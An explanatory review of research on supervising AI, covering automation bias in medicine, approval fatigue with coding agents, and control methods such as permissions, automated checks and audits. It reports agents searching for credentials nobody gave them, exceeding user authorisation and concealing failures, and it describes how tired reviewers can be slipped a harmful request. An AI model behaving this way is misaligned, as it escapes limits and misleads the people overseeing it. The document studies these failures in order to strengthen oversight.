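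A prospective trial in Norway found no significant lasting loss in doctors' ability to detect polyps after they used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. Among experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly from the first period to the last.

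The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skills but made less effort because they were used to help. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss, since some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the final period. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may simply have improved with time. So far, the evidence that AI erodes medical skill is weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

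### What a reviewer catches in 1,000 cases

How much protection a reviewer provides depends on how many errors the system makes and what share of them she detects. If the system handles *N* cases with error rate *e*, and she detects a share *d* of its errors, she catches *Ned* of the *Ne* errors and misses *Ne*(1 − *d*).

Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases, so that 1,000 cases contain 20 errors. The eye-tracking study provides illustrative detection rates of 71% for someone working unaided and 39% for someone relying on the AI. The table repeats the calculation for a system ten times more reliable.

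| System's error rate | Reviewer's detection rate | Errors met | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 20 | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| 2% | 39% | 20 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| 0.2% | 71% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2% | 39% | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The less attentive reviewer of the better system catches, on average, less than one error in 1,000 cases. Yet she misses only 1.2, while the attentive reviewer of the worse system misses 5.8. Poor supervision alone therefore does not justify rejecting reliable automation, though the reviewer cannot be counted on as a strong second barrier.

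Reviewers also change correct answers. If the less attentive reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of the first system's 980 correct answers, she adds 9.8 errors and removes 7.8, so her work makes the results slightly worse. She breaks even when her rate of wrong overrides equals *ed*/(1 − *e*). This rate falls as the system becomes more reliable, from about 0.8% for the first system to 0.08% for the better one.

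This treats all errors as equally serious, but they often are not. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test, so a reviewer who adds more errors than she removes can still be worth having.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, where *g* is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They did worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

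The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

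Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This is discouraging for the supervision of highly capable systems, because the supervisor is usually worse at the task than the AI.

These results are now partly out of date. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is very different from supervising an agent through a long task. A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, found a similar pattern with a large language model. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and the median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

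Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, give a more hopeful interpretation. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks in which participants never learned the right answers. Participants received the answers as feedback in only ten papers. When they received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31.

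Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. But none of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. Feedback is also hard to provide in some jobs. A radiologist, for example, may not learn that she missed a cancer until long after she read the scan.

### When human review helps

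The strongest evidence that doctors work well with AI comes from screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. Sánchez reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Because the trial did not test AI alone, it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

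Several colonoscopy trials have also found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI. Repici and colleagues, in a randomised trial of 685 patients, found adenomas in 54.8% of examinations with AI and 40.4% without. In Denmark, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reported rates of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without among 795 patients. The Danish gain was significant only among experts, whereas in Norway only the less experienced doctors benefited, so it remains unclear which doctors AI helps most.

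Budzyń and colleagues also caution that if using AI makes doctors less careful without it, trials comparing examinations with and without AI measure it against an artificially weak alternative. At the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. After its introduction, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without it during the same months.

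Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with screening than with open-ended diagnosis because screening output is easier to check. A doctor can look at a spot that the software has marked, but checking a fluently worded diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Doctors also steer the camera and look at the bowel throughout a colonoscopy, so they are less likely to lose track of the situation than someone watching a control panel.

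Automation can also free attention for more important work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation seems most useful when the workload is high.

Training has a mixed record. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those whose advice contained no planted errors. The course did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

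Regular practice without the system would address the loss of skill more directly. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or time on a simulator where manual control was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted the training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

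### From cockpits and clinics to AI agents

Researchers have demonstrated automation bias in flight simulators and in several kinds of medical imaging, but results from one medical task may not apply to another. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan.

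The claim that people are poor at supervising AI agents rests more on inference. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of agents degrades the abilities people need to oversee them. They cite early evidence that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This evidence is consistent with automation bias, but it doesn't show how many errors the programmers miss or whether their skills have declined. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotation of overseers and training in recognising fatigue. These proposals draw on older automation research and still need testing with agents.

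Supervising an agent could be easier or harder than the control-room work Bainbridge described. An agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can often stop and wait while its user works out what has happened. But an agent's user usually has other work to do, whereas a plant operator's whole job is to supervise.

Vigilance also declines when failures are rare. A user who corrects her agent several times an hour still gets practice and feedback. If a later version makes one serious mistake a month, she will be much closer to the position of Bainbridge's operator.

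## What happens to human review when AI agents take many actions?

An AI agent's user faces a stream of different actions, whereas Bainbridge's operator watched one process that ran much the same way every day. Many agents ask the user to approve actions one at a time. Most of the evidence about how people cope comes from programming, where agents change files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Coding agents have usually asked for permission before running commands, because a wrong one can delete a database or publish confidential code.

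### What agents add to the older problem

If an agent makes 200 requests a day and its user spends 30 seconds reviewing each, she needs 100 minutes. Three such agents would take up five hours. At five seconds a request, she could get through one agent's requests in under 17 minutes, but she could hardly work out what an unfamiliar command does in that time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace the people reviewing them. It can begin long before anything visibly fails, so an organisation may not know it has a problem.

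The steps are also hard to read. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. The participants ran three tasks at once and could check screenshots and a written record of each step. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong result. In another task, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the website showed only two.

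Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a clearer display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, because a user who feels sure has little reason to check again. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

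Harm can also build up across many small actions, as with the secretary agent's refusals to students. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives another example, adapted from the company's incident log. An agent met an access error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Opening one configuration file is routine, so a user who approved each search separately might never realise that the agent was looking for credentials nobody had given it.

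The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, so she has a stake in approving its actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations separate the two roles so that whoever approves an action does not benefit from it. An individual programmer using a coding agent nearly always fills both roles.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many actions in a row. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, are consistent with it. The engineering post describing the search for credentials reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

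A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of an agent's commands if 97% were harmless. A more informative comparison is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, but 3% of single actions. So how often people disagree with the same product can depend on what they are judging.

Several things could explain that gap. A plan comes before the work starts, describes its purpose in ordinary language and appears far less often than a permission request. It also gives people more to disagree about. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% does not measure how often people detect danger.

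*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, in an experiment with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at stopping a problematic action as strongly once it was visible. Reviewing a plan seems to prevent some problems, but it does not make users much better at noticing those that remain.

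Many Claude Code users have chosen to be asked for permission less often. According to the August announcement, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that requires approval of every action may therefore find that its staff have turned the checks off.

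Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares an agent that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second agent's reviewer may be approving by habit when the one dangerous request arrives, even though that agent looks safer. Turan simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls after a certain number of requests and found that referring every action let more dangerous ones through than referring a well-chosen share. An attacker could exploit this by burying a harmful request among dozens of harmless ones. Turan assumed the decline in reliability rather than measuring it, so the simulation does not show how quickly real reviewers tire.

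### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic's August announcement includes an experiment that measured whether people detect dangerous requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

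The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The company reported that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other numbers in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

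| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when both the person and the check allow it, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%: 137 that both catch, 800 that only the check catches, and 6 that only the person catches. The person alone would stop 13.6% and the check alone 89.0%, so adding the person to the check raises detection by only 0.6 percentage points.

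A second reviewer is most useful when she notices what the first one misses. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they would have caught about 16 if they had been equally good at spotting every kind of command. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to spot too.

However, the calculation combines two separate results, and nobody observed a person and the check working together. A user who saw only the few requests that the check flagged might read them carefully, or she might equally assume they were probably fine. The table doesn't show which would happen, so it is weak evidence against human review in general, though it is much better evidence against asking a person to approve everything.

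The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Anthropic does not say whether it chose those points at random. If hasty testers were more likely than careful ones to reach a fiftieth request, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

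At the start of a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, testers already missed about 83% of the commands. Shorter sessions and regular breaks could at best restore that level of performance. Most of the misses must have another cause, such as habits the testers brought with them, commands they did not understand, or having little to lose.

That last possibility is the main reason not to apply the 13.6% figure to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code, and they would not have lost a database or a job by making a mistake. A programmer with access to her employer's live systems may be more careful. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful.

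Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated check the default for most individual subscribers. It has not released the individual results, and the announcement does not include how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped by mistake, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Elsewhere, Anthropic has reported that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the 89%. But the check did less well on actions that agents had really attempted, missing 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised.

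Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Anthropic itself advises customers to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

The company's data from real use point the same way as the experiment, but less strongly. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which method to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The sample covers only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data, and an AI model graded them.

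### Do experienced users watch, or stop watching?

People who no longer approve each action may still be supervising in some other way, according to Anthropic's interpretation of its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions. The study counts work in turns, each of which starts when the user gives an instruction and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts it.

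Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users, which suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

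The rise in interruptions is evidence for this view, but it has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users start with settings that require approval, so part of the change may only reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences. The data on experience cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day and may have worked differently from the typical beginner from the start.

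Users do not always interrupt an agent to correct it. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption rate also cannot measure how often users should have stepped in but did not.

When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in the complex tasks that are hardest to get right. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users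 who give agents more independence.

Claude made these classifications too, and Anthropic's staff found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats the percentages as upper limits. Customers may also review results later, which Anthropic's data would not show.

Independent evidence suggests that programmers supervise an agent mostly after it has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, while in 45.7% they let it finish and then corrected it, reported a failure or rejected the work.

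Anthropic also found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it. It presents these questions as an important kind of oversight, because the agent itself asks the person to get involved again. The data from Baumann and colleagues cast some doubt on this finding, because the agents they studied rarely stopped to ask. About 69% of those data come from Claude Code, so a difference between products is unlikely to fully explain the discrepancy. However, the volunteers were early adopters working on public projects, and may have given different instructions from the average customer.

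Users may check code least when the agent writes nearly all of it. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept. Users accepted 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% when they and the agent both wrote code. Code from those sessions also introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher acceptance could mean better work or less checking. The security results make less checking more plausible, although an automated scanner counted the weaknesses and the projects also differed in other ways.

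The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked through the agents' reasoning. Instead, they relied on rough signs, such as a task taking unusually long. When an agent went off course, some found it easier to stop and start again than to redirect it. One developer still read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Another had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit".

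Reviewing finished work is also difficult. Developers said agent-written code was harder to understand than their own, and one spent a good while working out how to change a font size. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, they felt obliged to recheck everything in case it had altered something else. These accounts come from a few people, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which need less live monitoring. Longer tasks might lead them to watch more closely, or make watching even less practical.

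Anthropic is right that people can give up step-by-step approval without giving up oversight. But "active monitoring" is a less accurate description of the evidence, since most correction seems to happen after the work is done. Correcting work afterwards is often good enough for programmers, because they can test code and discard it before anyone uses it, but it can't undo an email that has already gone to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

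### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues give a more pessimistic account of the same behaviour, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's point about unused skills to describe a vicious circle. A user who cannot keep up with her agent starts to skim, trust fluent explanations and approve by habit. The agent also does the searching, comparing and problem-solving that would have kept her judgement in practice, so her next review is worse and she relies on these shortcuts even more.

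Training may create a feedback loop that weakens human review. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training on their approvals will favour agents that produce short, confident summaries. The agents then become easier to approve and harder to check, though no developer intended this.

The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's figures and the interviews with developers suggest that users do take such shortcuts, but Passi co-wrote the interview study, so it does not independently confirm his argument. The claim that users' abilities then decline rests on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing and medicine. The paper presents the training loop as a potential danger but has no measurements of it.

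The fall from 17% to 5% in the August experiment does not prove Mitchell and colleagues' claim that months of use cause lasting damage. A tester who misses a command after 50 requests may be as capable as ever the next morning. To check for lasting damage, a researcher would have to test the same people repeatedly.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to treat search results with some suspicion. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while its plan is already under way. They also expect agents to change too fast for people's habits to keep up. Their reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but not that people cannot learn to do it. The February study suggests that people do change how they work as they gain experience, but nobody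 has measured whether their new habits help them catch more mistakes.

Others think this is a design problem that better explanations and logs would solve. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because users need attention and judgement to make use of an explanation. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people faster and more confident but not noticeably more accurate, which supports that doubt.

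Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues both think that approving every action is a poor form of oversight, and Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require it. Anthropic thinks users who stop approving every action learn when to step in, while Mitchell and colleagues think they lose the ability to know when they should. Interruption and approval rates do not show which view is right, because both rates depend on how often the agent is wrong as well as on how well the user is watching.

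Mitchell and colleagues suggest a more direct measure, in which an organisation plants known errors in an agent's work and records how many the agent's users catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Repeating the test with the same people over several months, on their own projects, would show whether their detection rate rises or falls with experience.

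## How can people keep control without approving every action?

The research leader in the earlier example doesn't have to read every reply to supervise her secretary agent. She can set its limits before it starts, have software stop it at certain points while it works, and inspect what it did afterwards.

### Before the agent starts

Managers have long delegated work this way. The management writer Peter Drucker advised them to set goals and limits beforehand, leave the subordinate to do the work, and assess the result. Baum and colleagues adapt the idea to AI agents by having the user write down what a human assistant would pick up. A human secretary learns much of what matters from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she understands the reason for a rule. An AI agent lacks this background, and talking to it does not guarantee that it will behave differently later.

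They call the written result a "normative agenda". It sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and duties should guide it when no rule settles the case, and when it must refer a matter to a person. The group leader's agenda might include three rules and one escalation condition:

- Rule 1: Answer routine messages and arrange meetings. If two people want the same slot, the group's own students come first.
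- Rule 2: Send the group's unpublished results only to their co-authors.
- Rule 3: Decline interview requests from journalists outside the contact list.
- Escalation condition: Ask the group leader before refusing the same student a second time in one month.

Much of this follows from her roles. She owes confidentiality to her university and time to her students, so a provider could supply sensible defaults for someone in her position. But her roles can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report to the funder is due. The agenda must then either rank the two or require the agent to ask her.

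Written rules have no effect unless something makes the agent follow them. Developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build limits into its decision process, or impose limits from outside, for example with a mail server that rejects certain recipients. Baum and colleagues cite a design by Jahn and colleagues that builds limits into the decision process. In it, one component works out which types of action are permissible, another chooses the most useful of them, and a guard blocks everything else.

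After the agent has worked for a while, the user inspects the results and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this cycle of specification, action and inspection a spiral because each round should make the agenda clearer.

### Four points of failure

The cycle can fail when the agenda is written, when it is converted into a form the agent can use, when the agent acts, or during the inspection.

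| Point of failure | What goes wrong with the secretary agent | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Rule 2 covers the group's own results but not a manuscript that an outside collaborator sent in confidence. The agent forwards the manuscript. | The group leader |
| Translation | The software applies the escalation condition only to student email addresses. Doctoral students have staff addresses, so it never protects them. | The provider |
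| Compliance | The agent has the correct list of co-authors, but a stranger claims to have joined the project and it sends him the results. | The provider |
| Inspection | The agent refuses six students once each, so the escalation condition never applies. The log shows the pattern, but nobody reads it. | The group leader, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

Each failure needs a different remedy. Rewriting Rule 2 would not have stopped the agent from believing the stranger, because the rule was already right. To tell the failures apart, an investigator needs the agenda as the user wrote it, the agenda as the software stored it, and a record of what the agent did.

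Several failures can contribute to the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that the user and the provider may then each be fully answerable, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount they have to divide. In practice, it is still unclear whom the injured person should approach first.

### What designers must make possible

A careful user cannot make up for software that lacks the necessary functions. Baum and colleagues set three requirements for it:

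- Articulability: the user can express reasons and exceptions, which a flat list of prohibitions would lose.
- Inspectability: she can compare a long series of actions with the agenda. A million machine-readable justifications that nobody can read would not be enough.
- Modifiability: she can change one consideration without retraining the whole system, and the change takes effect before her next inspection.

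*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) had already proposed four properties for systems in which people and AI work together. First, the system should have an explicitly defined range of morally sensitive situations in which it may operate. Second, the people and the software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. Third, a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, there should be explicit links between what the software does and the actions of people who know they are responsible. The secretary agent would lack the third property if the university held the group leader responsible for its emails but allowed only the IT department to change its rules.

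That example also shows why the analysis should include more than the user. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) divides an autonomous system into components and arranges the people, organisations and processes around it by how directly they influence its operation. A driver influences a car directly, while its designers and regulators influence it less directly, for example by changing how later versions behave. For the secretary agent, this approach would also include the provider and the IT department, which may control settings the group leader never sees.

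Calvert intends the framework for any field, but the work it builds on comes mainly from weapons, automated driving and healthcare. In driving, researchers have scored how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Nobody has shown that such scores would predict which office agents cause harm.

### While the agent works

Calvert also describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons. Under "boxed autonomy", people confine the system to a set operating area. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised autonomy", people monitor the system throughout and intervene when necessary. Continuous monitoring is the hardest to sustain, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, so tight limits and a few points of approval would work better for an office agent.

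Limits on permissions are the simplest of these measures. If the agent has no access to the folder of unpublished manuscripts, it cannot send them to anyone, however persuasive a stranger's message is. The limit works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, provided that it cannot change its own permissions. But the limit also makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer answer a co-author's question about a manuscript. Permissions are also imprecise, since an agent that is allowed to send email can arrange a meeting or insult a funder.

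The user can reserve approval for the actions that matter most. Liu and Xu propose three tiers based on risk. AI may handle low-risk routine work, such as data entry, by itself. In moderate-risk work, such as content moderation, it proposes decisions under human supervision. In high-risk work, such as surgery, a person decides and AI only assists. Liu and Xu add that the person's decision must take effect, since a doctor who rejects a diagnosis has no authority if the software keeps that diagnosis in place.

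Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of requests. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would ask for approval fewer than two times on average. The reduction depends on the job, though. Almost no email can be undone once sent, so the secretary agent would again ask about nearly every reply. If routine emails were held for an hour before sending, most could be cancelled in that time, and the group leader could limit approval to high-stakes messages.

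Thresholds for single actions still miss harm that builds up across actions, as with the refusals to students. In another example from Baum and colleagues, the agent gradually forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, each time for a reasonable purpose. A counter that stops the agent after the second recipient would catch this.

### Automated review

A separate program can examine each proposed action, let routine ones through and refer doubtful ones to a person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating checks that need no judgement, such as whether a recipient is on the list of co-authors. Many products also use an AI model to judge whether an action fits the user's instructions.

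Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful, and the program refers 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones to the reviewer. She then receives about 14 cases, nearly a third of them harmful, which largely removes the problem of watching for something that almost never happens. If the program instead refers 10% of the harmless actions, she receives about 104 cases, only 4% of them harmful, and her attention is likely to suffer again.

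Referring flagged actions to a reviewer stops fewer harmful actions than blocking them all, because she may approve some by mistake. If the program flags 90% of harmful actions and she recognises 70% of those, together they stop 63%, whereas automatic blocking would stop 90%. However, she can also release the ten or so harmless actions that the program would have blocked. Referral therefore makes sense where blocking harmless actions causes serious problems, and automatic blocking makes sense where letting a harmful action through would be disastrous.

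### After the agent has acted

Logs are useful only if they don't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions, because agents sometimes conceal failures. They also suggest giving the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a file that the organisation has deleted, to see whether it reports the problem or invents a summary.

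The user cannot read every reply, so she has to check a sample. If a share *p* of the agent's replies are wrong and she checks *n* of them at random, her chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, assuming she recognises every error she reads. With 50 replies, the chance is 92% if 5% of replies are wrong, about 40% if 1% are wrong and only 5% if one in a thousand is wrong. Random sampling therefore works well for finding common mistakes but poorly for finding rare disasters. It would also miss the pattern of refusals to students, which the group leader can see only if she sorts the refusals by recipient.

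Baum and colleagues see inspection as more than a way to grade the agent. It can show the user a commitment she never wrote down or an unresolved conflict between two duties. It can also let other people object, such as a student who has good grounds to complain about a rule that the agent followed perfectly.

People can loosen limits as well as tighten them. Under graduated autonomy, they relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The group leader might approve every reply for a month, then let the agent answer scheduling requests by itself but keep approval for anything about unpublished work. Amazon's cloud business has proposed that systems should also automatically reduce their own autonomy after a security incident.

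A good record supports less autonomy than it may seem to. If the group leader checks 300 replies and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At 200 replies a day, that would be two mistakes daily. The record counts only if somebody actually checked the replies, since 300 approvals from a tired user may reflect fatigue as much as reliability. Updating the underlying model or moving the system to different work also weakens the old record.

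### Keeping the overseer capable

All these methods leave people fewer decisions, so it matters more that people make them well. Mitchell and colleagues propose support that protects people's attention while they decide and their skill over the longer term.

Deliberate friction means making the user think before she can approve. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it cannot anchor her judgement. At an important decision, the software might prompt her to say what evidence would change her mind. The agent could also finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, so that she can judge how they fit. Such pauses belong at only a few important points, because a user who had to answer a question before every email would soon answer without thinking.

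Organisations can also rotate people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI, and split long supervision shifts among several people. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without the system, so that somebody in the organisation still understands it. The group leader, for example, could answer her own mail one morning a week. They also recommend removing targets that reward high output, because an employee whose bonus depends on speed has a reason not to look closely.

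Employers could measure whether oversight is deteriorating. A reviewer may have stopped thinking about what they approve if review time falls while approvals stay constant, or if review time stays level as the work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to evaluate staff. The measure may also become unreliable once reviewers are judged by it, since they can leave a window open for two minutes before clicking "approve".

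Mitchell and colleagues list proposals drawn partly from earlier research, but they did not test them together. They cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company selling agents has little reason to add friction unless customers or regulators demand it.

### Who answers when nobody was careless?

Suppose the group leader's agenda was sound, the software worked as it should and she inspected the logs, but a confidential draft still reached a competitor by a route nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the people affected an account. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept from their co-author, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. The duty is "strict" in a sense similar to the legal one, because it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

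The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view because he thinks a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity, at the time she acted, to respond to the reasons against what she did. Nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the person who wrote Rule 2 had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. By writing the rule, she was already responding to the reasons against leaks, and that is enough to make it fair to ask her for an explanation.

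She can answer for what happened without accepting blame. She may justify it by showing that nothing was wrong with her agenda, or excuse it by admitting a gap she could not reasonably have known about. She may also show that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. Sometimes she can only apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The people whose interests the agenda should have protected, such as the student or the collaborator, are entitled to ask her to answer, even if nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

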